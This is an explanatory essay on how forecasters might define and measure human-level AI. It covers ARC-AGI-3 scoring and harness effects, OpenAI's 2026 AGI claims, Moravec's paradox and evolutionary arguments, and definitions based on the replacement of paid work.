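Burnell and colleagues highlight two profiles. A system that beats the sample's median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. A system that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would still want to scrutinize it further, since no sample contains every human talent.

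The lower of these two bars is higher than it sounds. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty, but far fewer are above it on all ten. If the faculties were independent, the share would be

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024, or about 0.1%.

The true share is larger, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Even so, a machine that passes would be more evenly capable than most of the people it is meant to resemble.

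Burnell and colleagues show only hypothetical profiles because many of the tests don't exist yet. They find large gaps in existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The proposal is a better plan for recognising human-level AI than the earlier ones, but nobody can use it yet to settle a forecast.

Legg, one of its authors, calls a modest version of the target "minimal AGI", meaning an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, which is roughly the median profile. It need not match Einstein or Mozart. In November 2026 Legg gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

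### Testing how efficiently a machine learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks most tests of this sort measure the wrong thing. With enough training data, developers can make a system skilled at almost any task, so skill alone doesn't show how intelligent it is. In 2019 he proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. If a person learns a board game in an afternoon and a program needs ten million practice games to play equally well, the person is more intelligent by this definition, at least for that game.

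Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its tests are puzzles that require no language and almost no outside knowledge. In the first two versions, a test-taker looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

Keeping the puzzles new is difficult. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) suspects that developers' models had seen huge numbers of similar puzzles in training, intentionally or not. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own number code for colours in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although nobody had told it the code or mentioned the benchmark.

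ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a handful of possible actions, and must discover both how the game works and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

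An AI that takes 20 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15.

This scoring rule can rank a system that gets stuck partway through a game above one that finishes it. A system that completes the first three of five levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. One that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. That is defensible for Chollet's purposes, since he wants to measure efficient learning. Anyone who only wants to know whether AI can eventually work out an unfamiliar game should also look at how many levels it completes.

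For the human comparison, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among those who completed it, so it excludes people who gave up. The foundation's claim that humans solve 100% of the games is true of humans collectively, but a typical visitor to the testing centre might fail several.

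At launch the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### What counts as the system?

That score rose very quickly, and part of the rise came from changes outside the models. A model plays the game through software called a harness, which passes it each new screen and sends back its moves. The harness also determines what the model can remember from one move to the next.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described one setting that kept the model's reasoning from earlier moves and another that compressed long histories so the model could keep using them. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

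ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore published two results for the next model in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. The score also depended on how much the model thought. On the standard harness, Astra scored only 38.6% at medium effort. That run cost about $48,000, compared with $26,000 at maximum effort, because Astra needed more moves when it thought less.

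The gap between the two setups persisted with the next model. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, but only with the adapter, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Two months of model development therefore added about 8 points on the standard harness, while changing the harness added about 30.

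ARC Prize has good reasons to distrust some harnesses. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. The harness's developers had seen some of the public games and, in effect, solved part of the problem themselves, so a score from such a system measures their intelligence as well as the model's.

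The provider adapter seems much less suspect. It preserves the model's own reasoning, just as a human player remembers why they made the last move. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because the parts are hard to separate and customers use them together. They admit this has an odd consequence, a bit like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

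The 100% score probably better measures whether the AI can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, while the 70.3% score is more useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. But a forecasting question asking whether any frontier model would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of November 2026 could resolve to yes or no, depending on which harness its author meant.

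A high score can also come from a system nobody would call general. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an entry that runs offline. The competition has its own hidden games, so this score isn't strictly comparable with Astra's 70.3%. A very low score is good evidence that a system lacks something people have, provided the harness isn't to blame, but a high score is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing.

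### The choices hidden in "human-level"

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that a claim of general intelligence has no definite meaning until someone specifies the range of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use.

A small example shows why the mix of tasks matters. Say a system scores 95% on self-contained problems and 40% on problems that require learning over several weeks, while people score 80% on both. If a tenth of the test consists of the long problems, the system averages

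0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5%,

comfortably above the human score. If half of the test does, it averages 67.5% and falls well short. The system is the same in both cases, and the two testers could both say honestly that they were measuring general ability.

Majumdar also proves that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. This matters less in practice, because a large sample of tasks can provide strong evidence, though not certainty. Similar theorems rule out a program that decides whether any given piece of software plays good chess, but people can still judge chess programs by their tournament results.

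Anyone who writes a forecasting question about human-level AI has to make at least these choices:

- Which people? Burnell and colleagues use adults with a secondary education, Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, and TED-AI requires a match for top experts.
- One person, or everyone together? Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude the combined knowledge of all educated people. HLMI and the AGI of the LEAP survey require a machine to beat professionals in every field they cover, which no human being has ever done.
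- With which tools? If a system can search the web during a history test, the test no longer measures what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues want the human sample to have the same tools as the AI.
- How fast, and at what price? A system that needs six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that needs a minute. HLMI has to be cheaper than a worker, but most cognitive definitions set no limit on cost.
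- With how much help? Aguilera Briones notes that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't say whether it is enough for a system to perform well when somebody prompts it, or whether it must act on its own initiative.
- Mind only, or body too? In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects.

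Under the strictest answers to all six questions, "human-level AI" would mean a robot that outperforms every living expert, quickly, cheaply and without help. Under the loosest, it could mean a chatbot with a search engine that does as well as an average adult when someone asks it the right questions.

### Has it arrived?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that large language models were already general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate questions. By that standard, even the first, barely articulate language models counted as AGI. In early 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues went further and claimed that human-level AI already existed.

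OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined them with some hedging on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

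Brockman pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", though it saw Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation. Gary Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was impressed by the model and said much the same about the benchmark. He expected Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Forecasters could turn this into a test by having sceptics search for such tasks and declaring human-level AI when they stop finding any. ARC Prize already does something similar by building a new benchmark when AI masters the old one. But the date would depend on how hard the sceptics looked,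 and their search would have no definite end.

Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to OpenAI's definitions of AGI. The company has described AGI both as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and as systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked of the second description, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She argued that nobody can establish that Astra is AGI while the term has no stable definition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an irrelevant marketing term.

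Johnson is right about the term on its own, but some specific definitions do give answers. AGI arrived years ago by Agüera y Arcas' standard. By Chollet's standard, Astra has closed the gap that one benchmark measures, and nobody knows how many other gaps remain. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, requires a system to learn and reason much better than we do after reading far less, and he thinks today's machines don't qualify. Legg evidently didn't think even minimal AGI had arrived by November, two months after Brockman's announcement, because he put the chance of its arriving before 2028 at 65% rather than near 100%.

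For several years, a great deal of money could have depended on whether AGI had arrived, because under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its right to use OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Many people suspected that this gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. A phrase like "as smart as a human" is a poor basis for settling such a large dispute. According to jasmi.news, citing a report in The Information, the companies instead agreed that, for the contract's purposes, AGI meant AI systems capable of making $100 billion in profit.

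An accountant could check that number, but it has little to do with intelligence. Saudi Aramco, an oil company, made more than $100 billion in 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Conversely, a brilliant system could make no profit if its competitors were just as brilliant and charged less.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since revised their agreement, and Brockman told reporters at the Astra briefing that AGI no longer triggered anything in it. Under the old terms, his welcome to the AGI era might have started a dispute over Microsoft's rights, but by September 2026 no contract required anyone to decide whether AGI had arrived.

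## Is the human mind a good yardstick for economically valuable work?

Several researchers think human ability is a misleading standard for forecasting when machines will do valuable work, even if it is a natural one for judging a machine's mind. Evolution shaped our abilities long before paid work existed, so we may be very good at catching a ball but, by any absolute standard, mediocre at auditing a company. AI could therefore surpass us at much of the work we pay for while still failing a test of human-level ability.

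### The argument from evolution

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, such as spotting a snake or keeping their footing on a slope.
2. Accounting, programming and mathematics came too late for selection to fit us to them. People have kept written accounts for about 5,000 years, or some 200 generations, and for most of that time hardly anyone could write. Programming is about three generations old.
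3. Human performance at these tasks may therefore be far below the best possible.
4. AI may pass us at them long before it matches us at perception and movement, which are hundreds of millions of years old.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that our senses and muscles draw on a billion years of evolution, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because we haven't mastered it.

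Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared human abilities to a landscape and computer performance to water rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were lowlands that had flooded decades earlier, and the water was just reaching the foothills of chess and theorem proving. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the mountain peaks, which he expected to be submerged within another half century, by about 2048.

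Moravec also estimated how badly arithmetic suits us. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (a MIPS is a million computer instructions per second) to do the work of a human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he credited it with 100 million MIPS. Yet he put our ability to do general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or one instruction per second. The ratio is

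10⁻⁶ / 10⁸ = 10⁻¹⁴,

so somebody doing sums gets less than one part in a hundred trillion of what the same hardware could deliver. The figure is very rough, since it assumes that the rest of the brain works like a retina, but it could be wrong by a factor of a million and still make the point.

Humans are much better suited to chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, which Moravec estimated was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS. Since the two played almost equally well, he reckoned that Kasparov used his brain at about 1/30 of its full efficiency.

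The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. Even if people perform far below the best possible level, building a machine that does better may not be easy. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that people are bad at identifying hit songs and predicting share prices, and that AI, as far as anyone knows, is bad at both too.

### Chess as a milestone

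Before 1997, many people would have called beating the world chess champion a sign of general intelligence. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky expected it within ten years, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. It took about three times as long, and the winning machine could do almost nothing else. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) adds that the machine needed a person to move its pieces. Predicting the right year for the win would have helped a forecaster very little in predicting when computers could run an office.

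Even in chess, the date when programs reached "human level" depends on which human is the standard. By Moravec's figures, the best programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. A straight line between those points passes 1,500, the level of a decent amateur, in about 1971. Using the champion as the standard instead of an amateur therefore makes the date about 26 years later.

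### Which skills did evolution refine?

Moravec's explanation can't be complete, because basic communication is also very old and computers are far better at it than we are, at least if you measure how much information they exchange per second. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, a newsletter issue for Epoch AI, therefore proposes two conditions that a skill must meet before we should expect evolution to have optimised it highly:

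- It is old, so natural selection has had plenty of time to improve it.
- Doing it better greatly increases an animal's chance of passing on its genes.

Sight and movement meet both conditions. Communication doesn't meet the second, because an unusually good communicator gains little when the rest of its species communicates badly. Human reasoning doesn't meet the first, because the abilities that separate us from chimpanzees evolved too recently.

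Evolution can't have written these skills into us directly. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes and the contents of the brain's 100 trillion connections at about 100 terabytes, which is 250,000 times as much. The genome has room only for the brain's general design, its way of learning and some basic instincts. Everything else comes from experience. If a brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, and thirty years last about 10⁹ seconds, growing up takes

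10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

Leading AI systems already use at least that much computation in training, and much more data. If their learning algorithms were as good as the brain's, they would be superhuman at everything. They weren't when Erdil wrote, so he infers that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks, and he expects those to be the tasks that meet both conditions.

Erdil also suggests a way to recognise such tasks. Natural selection tends to remove differences in skills that matter for survival, so people end up roughly equal at them, just as nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's. In mathematics, though, one person can easily be ten times as productive as another. If the best performers are far ahead of the median person after equal training, selection probably hasn't optimised the skill much, and AI should master it relatively early. This would explain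 why the paradox surprises us, since we call a task easy when everyone around us can do it.

The same reasoning complicates any attempt to date the arrival of "human-level" AI. People differ most at the skills AI should master first, so for those skills it matters most whether the benchmark is an ordinary person or an expert. The choice mattered a lot in chess but would hardly matter for walking across a room.

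Erdil expects AI to automate some work relatively early:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering, which also has abundant training data
- novels, music and digital art
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely, although he expects AI to make managers more productive without taking their posts.

Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons are automated later because their work needs dexterity. Working in person doesn't by itself protect a job from automation. Teachers and pharmacists mostly work face to face, but Erdil doesn't think their jobs need complex perception or movement.

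*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) extended these predictions to the American labour market. Three AI models rated more than 19,000 job tasks on four factors: how much people vary in performance, how much training data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and how big an advantage the brain's algorithms have. Management, science and technical jobs scored highest for exposure to automation, and construction, agriculture and maintenance jobs scored lowest. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. If that is right, AI will reach a large share of the economy's value sooner than a simple count of tasks suggests.

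The index shows what Erdil's theory implies, not whether it is true. Schaal's instructions described the factors to the models and gave examples, including debugging software, so it isn't surprising that the ratings match the theory. One of the models also rated almost every job with "technician" in the title as highly exposed, which put pharmacy technicians among the five most exposed occupations.

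### Chimpanzees and aeroplanes

Paul Christiano makes a version of this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), as part of a debate about whether AI will improve suddenly. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago and then became far more capable very quickly, and some people think AI could make a similar leap. Christiano replies that chimpanzee evolution is "not primarily selecting for making and using technology", or for doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes might make a chimp much better at these things. He adds that knowledge benefits the group far more than the individual who passes it on, and that selection acts on the individual.

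Christiano argued that AI will probably improve gradually, because its developers, unlike evolution, select for usefulness all along. He didn't claim that people are bad at science, but if our scientific ability is largely a by-product of selection for other things, there is little reason to think it is close to the limit.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, finds this plausible but far from fully convincing. He considers three possible explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture, and gives rough probabilities that each is the most important one:

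- Selection didn't act on cultural skills directly (45%).
- Culture isn't very useful to a species with weaker general and social skills than ours (40%).
- Cultural skills are too complex for such a species to acquire (15%).

The first of these fits Christiano's account. Ngo doubts it partly because many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite the same obstacle, perhaps by starting with close relatives. The other two together get 55%, and under either, culture depends on older abilities that selection had long been refining. Science would then be harder to reproduce than its recent origin suggests, because a machine might need those abilities too.

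Ngo uses arithmetic to explain why culture might suddenly become useful. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill survives for an average of 1/(1 − p) steps. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the average from 10 steps to 20. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable, even if evolution had always selected for it.

He also questions the assumption that developers will do better than evolution. They may train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks. AI would then also be imperfectly suited to valuable work, though for a different reason than human minds are.

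Daniel Kokotajlo uses birds and planes to make a related argument against the common claim that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. He argues that evolution tends to produce complex and efficient designs even where a crude one would serve our purposes. In the 1890s nobody fully understood how birds soar or steer, yet powered flight arrived at about the time that engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight.

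Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence because flight is only one case. He later admitted that an aircraft he had sketched to illustrate the argument wouldn't have worked as he described. He said the embarrassment made him take the possibility of missing insights more seriously.

Flight also shows how a yardstick can mislead. Suppose forecasters in 1900 had asked when machines would match birds at everything. Machines still don't, because no airliner can land on a twig or find its own food, so the forecasters would have missed commercial aviation. Kokotajlo still uses a human standard, TED-AI, in his forecasts, but it leaves out physical skills.

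### Are people general learners?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They deny that human intelligence is general at all, and think we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess only by comparison with other people. Writing a program that easily beats him is no longer particularly difficult. In the podcast interview that The Decoder reported, LeCun said that "we suck" at chess because we don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

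Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agrees that in practice any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he thinks the brain approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given enough time and memory, so in theory it can learn anything computable. He answered the chess example by pointing out that people invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

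Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. That is true, but most possible problems interest no one. A stronger objection to Hassabis would be that people can't learn some large class of valuable tasks, but the paper offers few examples, one of which is echolocation.

Hassabis has the stronger argument about how many different things people can learn, while LeCun has the stronger argument about how well we end up doing them. For example, almost anyone can learn chess, but nobody can beat a good chess program. The evolutionary argument depends only on LeCun's point. When a bank is choosing between an analyst and an AI for a particular report, it doesn't matter what else the analyst could have learned to do. But the breadth of human learning does matter for jobs whose tasks change from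 week to week, and the human mind remains a sensible standard for those jobs.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and can also do tasks that we can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks, much as Chollet would. Somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important, and the definition keeps human performance as its threshold.

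### Jobs and training data come from people

Another reply is that although evolution didn't prepare us for office work, people designed that work for one another. A bookkeeper adds up figures, rings a client about a missing receipt, and notices that an invoice looks odd. Employers combined these tasks because one person can do them all. A machine that is very good with figures but bad at talking to clients couldn't do the whole job.

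Earlier automation strengthens this reply. Computers displaced human calculators and record clerks decades ago, so today's jobs include less of the work we were worst at. They may therefore suit minds like ours better than a random list of useful tasks would.

However, employers can redesign jobs. For example, they could give the figures to a machine and have one person make the telephone calls for ten firms. Redesigning jobs may take a long time, as it did when factories electrified. The reply is therefore a better reason to expect slow deployment than slow progress in capability.

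Deep Blue owed little to the way people think, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they pick up many of our strengths, including common sense about everyday life that earlier programs lacked. This should make their abilities resemble ours more than the evolutionary argument suggests, particularly where people have written a lot about how to do something. Erdil himself rejects the idea that how hard a task is for people is unrelated to how hard it is for AI, because he thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on fundamentally similar principles.

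Training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. Once a model can write a plausible proof or program, its developers can have it try millions of times and reward the attempts that pass an automatic check. This is much harder to do for negotiating or fixing a leaking pipe, and a lot of what good negotiators and plumbers know has never been written down. Schaal found that better-paid work tends to need more of this unwritten knowledge, which partly offsets that work's greater exposure to AI on other grounds.

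### The uneven abilities of 2026 models

The recent record broadly fits the argument. By late 2025, as Physical Intelligence put it, language models could solve olympiad problems at gold-medal level but couldn't write down the answer with a pencil. The models have since gone far beyond school competitions in mathematics.

Several tests from early 2026 found a similar contrast within software, where robot hands can't be to blame:

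- On visual tasks that toddlers can do, the best model scored 49.7% and adults 94.1%, according to the news summary *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* (2026). The researchers blamed the models' habit of turning images into words, which loses detail.
- Models struggled to estimate size, speed and distance from video, as Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026) reported in January.
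- Gemini Deep Think, which could solve olympiad mathematics, read an analogue clock correctly only 50.1% of the time, according to Brandsit's *AI can get a PhD in physics*, which summarises Stanford's AI Index for 2026.

Newer models may well have beaten these scores. The clock result also fits poorly with the evolutionary argument, because clocks are much newer than arithmetic and nobody's survival depended on reading one. Almost any new skill relies on some ancient ability, so defenders of the argument can explain almost any result by choosing which ability to emphasise. For example, they could say that clock-reading relies on an ancient ability to judge angles.

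Social interaction doesn't fit well either. Moravec put it among the highest peaks, but language models were passing for human in short conversations while robots were still poor at household chores. Erdil's version explains this better, because language is new in evolutionary terms. Self-driving cars are a problem for both versions. Driving takes constant perception and quick control of movement, yet Narayanan says these cars are already much safer than human drivers.

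Narayanan's main complaint is that nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox. A fair test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. Researchers instead tend to discuss tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other. They ignore the thousands that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and those that are hard for both, such as reading undeciphered ancient scripts. Leaving out those two groups makes the paradox appear to hold even if it doesn't hold across all tasks.

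Advance predictions are more convincing than examples chosen afterwards, and Erdil has made some. In an influential study, Eloundou and colleagues treated a task's need for scientific skills as a reason to expect that it would be hard to automate with language models. Erdil (2025) took it as a reason to expect the opposite in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, because evolution gave us no special algorithms for science. Progress in mathematics since then has favoured Erdil's prediction. Schaal has published scores for every task, so in a few years researchers could run a much larger test by comparing those scores with what AI has learned to do.

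A rival explanation for the same progress is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, regardless of which skills our ancestors used. AI gets immediate and accurate feedback on chess moves, and it can get automatic feedback on many proofs and programs, but Narayanan points out that nothing comparable exists for legal arguments.

The two explanations give different predictions for work that is both new in evolutionary terms and hard to check, such as running a company or planning a lawsuit. The evolutionary argument implies that AI will automate this work fairly early, while the feedback explanation implies that it will do so late. Erdil's forecast draws on both, since he lists management among the early tasks but warns of severe data shortages. Anyone forecasting the automation of professional work needs a view on which factor matters more. AI's success in mathematics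 doesn't help much in deciding, because both explanations predicted it.

The argument also doesn't show that capable robots are far away. People cited computer vision as another example of Moravec's paradox until about 2012, when machines became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan notes that the main ideas behind that advance already existed when Moravec published his book. A breakthrough in robotics could be just as sudden, and a forecaster who relied on how long ago our motor skills evolved wouldn't predict it.

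### What uneven progress does to the forecast date

The evolutionary argument matters for choosing a milestone because it implies that AI will pass us at different tasks in very different years. Let tᵢ be the year in which AI passes people at task i, and let wᵢ be that task's share of the economy's value, with the shares adding up to 1. A milestone that requires every task arrives in the year of the last one:

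T(all) = max tᵢ.

A milestone that requires only a share θ of the value arrives as soon as the tasks AI has passed add up to that share:

T(θ) = the earliest year t in which the sum of wᵢ over all tasks with tᵢ ≤ t is at least θ.

Here is an invented economy with five kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Share of value | Year AI passes people | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and records | 25% | 2026 | 25% |
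| Software and data | 20% | 2027 | 45% |
| Research and design | 20% | 2028 | 65% |
| Management and sales | 30% | 2031 | 95% |
| Skilled manual repair | 5% | 2040 | 100% |

AI passes people at tasks worth half of the total value in 2028, at tasks worth 90% of it in 2031 and at all tasks in 2040, when it passes them at repairs. Setting the milestone at all tasks instead of half of the value delays the date by twelve years. If repairs took until 2060, the date for "all tasks" would move by twenty years and the other two dates wouldn't change.

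The dates also depend on the shares, and manual work is much more than 5% of any real economy. If you swap the last two shares, so that management is worth 5% and repairs 30%, the running total reaches only 70% in 2031. AI still passes half of the value in 2028, but it does not pass 90% until 2040. A forecast for half of the value is therefore less sensitive to guesses about robots than a forecast for nearly all of it.

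Requiring every task also pushes the date back when no single task is especially hard. Suppose there are five equally valuable tasks, and AI has an independent 50% chance of passing people at each one by 2030. The chance that it passes all five by then is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

It has a 50% chance of passing at least three tasks, which make up more than half of the value. Progress on one task usually comes with progress on others, so the actual chance of passing all of them is higher than 3%. If training on human text has made AI's strengths resemble ours, the dates for "half" and "all" will also be closer together, and the choice between them will matter less.

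One limit of the model is that a forecaster has to fix the shares at some date, say 2025, because prices and jobs will change as AI takes over some of the tasks. Another is that an AI that outperforms people at tasks worth half of the economy can't necessarily produce half of its output without them, since one unautomated task can hold up the rest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) shows that when physical tasks are such bottlenecks and cost too much to automate, workers keep a lasting share of national income.

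Humans are still the benchmark for each tᵢ, which is reasonable for paid work. A customer deciding whether to use an AI accountant compares it with the human accountant who would otherwise do the job, not the best possible accountant. But the human benchmark becomes a problem when a milestone requires AI to match humans at everything at once, because the date then depends on whatever humans do best relative to machines.

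HLMI is the clearest case of this problem. LEAP's AGI question has a milder version because it leaves out physical work, but its date still depends on the desk profession where AI takes longest to reach the milestone, even if hardly anybody works in it.

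## Should forecasts target the replacement of paid work?

Forecasters can ask when AI could take over the work that employers pay people to do, instead of asking how humanlike a machine's mind is. Wages already put a price on this work, so forecasters don't have to decide how much auditing a company matters compared with catching a ball. Employers also have good reason to judge a machine strictly, because a firm that relies on a bad AI bookkeeper can lose money and clients, while a tester who overrates a chatbot's reasoning loses little.

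Paid work also covers a lot of what people hope or fear AI will do. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, a newsletter essay from early 2025, points out that people already get paid to advance science, generate misinformation and carry out cyberattacks. *Beyond the Turing Test*, from the same newsletter, suggests asking whether AI can "hold down a job" instead of whether it can think. But some valuable work is unpaid, such as parents bringing up their own children.

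### From the employment test to remote jobs

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). The fraction of jobs machines could do would then measure progress towards human-level AI. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, ranks this test as more demanding than Goertzel's, which requires a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner, so a program without a body would fail.

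OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires machines to outperform people, not just do their jobs as Nilsson's standard does, but over a smaller share of the work. METR's briefing uses a third definition, in which AGI automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

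More recent forecasts often concern remote work. Ord's *Broad Timelines* cites a question about when AI systems could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Workers in these jobs already do everything through a computer, so the forecast doesn't depend on robots.

| Wording | Share of work | Physical work | Standard | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 2005 | Jobs people ordinarily do | Included | Able to do the job | Not stated |
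| OpenAI, 2018 | "Most" valuable work | Not stated | Better than humans | "Highly autonomous" |
| METR | Vast majority of non-physical work | Excluded | Expert | Not stated |
| Remote-jobs question | 99% of current fully remote jobs | Excluded | Able to replace the worker | Not stated |

None of the four mentions cost.

### What the wordings leave open

Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in every remote job but can't do the remaining 10% in any of them. Progress toward replacing remote workers would then be 90% if measured by tasks but zero if measured by whole jobs.

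"Most economically valuable work" is similarly ambiguous, since "most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages. It also matters whether the total includes physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and that the tasks they can do take up 34% of all working hours. If the three-quarters is also a share of hours, physical tasks make up about 0.34 / 0.75 = 45% of working time. An AI with no body could therefore never do 99% of the country's work, but it could do most of it by hours and probably a larger majority by wages, because the workers whose tasks robots can do tend to earn less.

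Adding a cost limit can move a milestone's date by decades. Robots can do many physical tasks, but Anthropic finds them cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. HLMI and LEAP's AGI question both set a cost limit, but a forecaster using OpenAI's definition has to guess the limit.

A question about "replacing translators" also doesn't specify how good the AI must be. An AI might be good enough to replace an agency's weakest translator several years before it could replace the best one. It's similarly unclear whether an AI that needs supervision counts as a replacement. If AI drafts the contracts that five lawyers used to write and a sixth lawyer checks them, you could say that AI has replaced five lawyers, or that it has replaced none because it still can't work alone.

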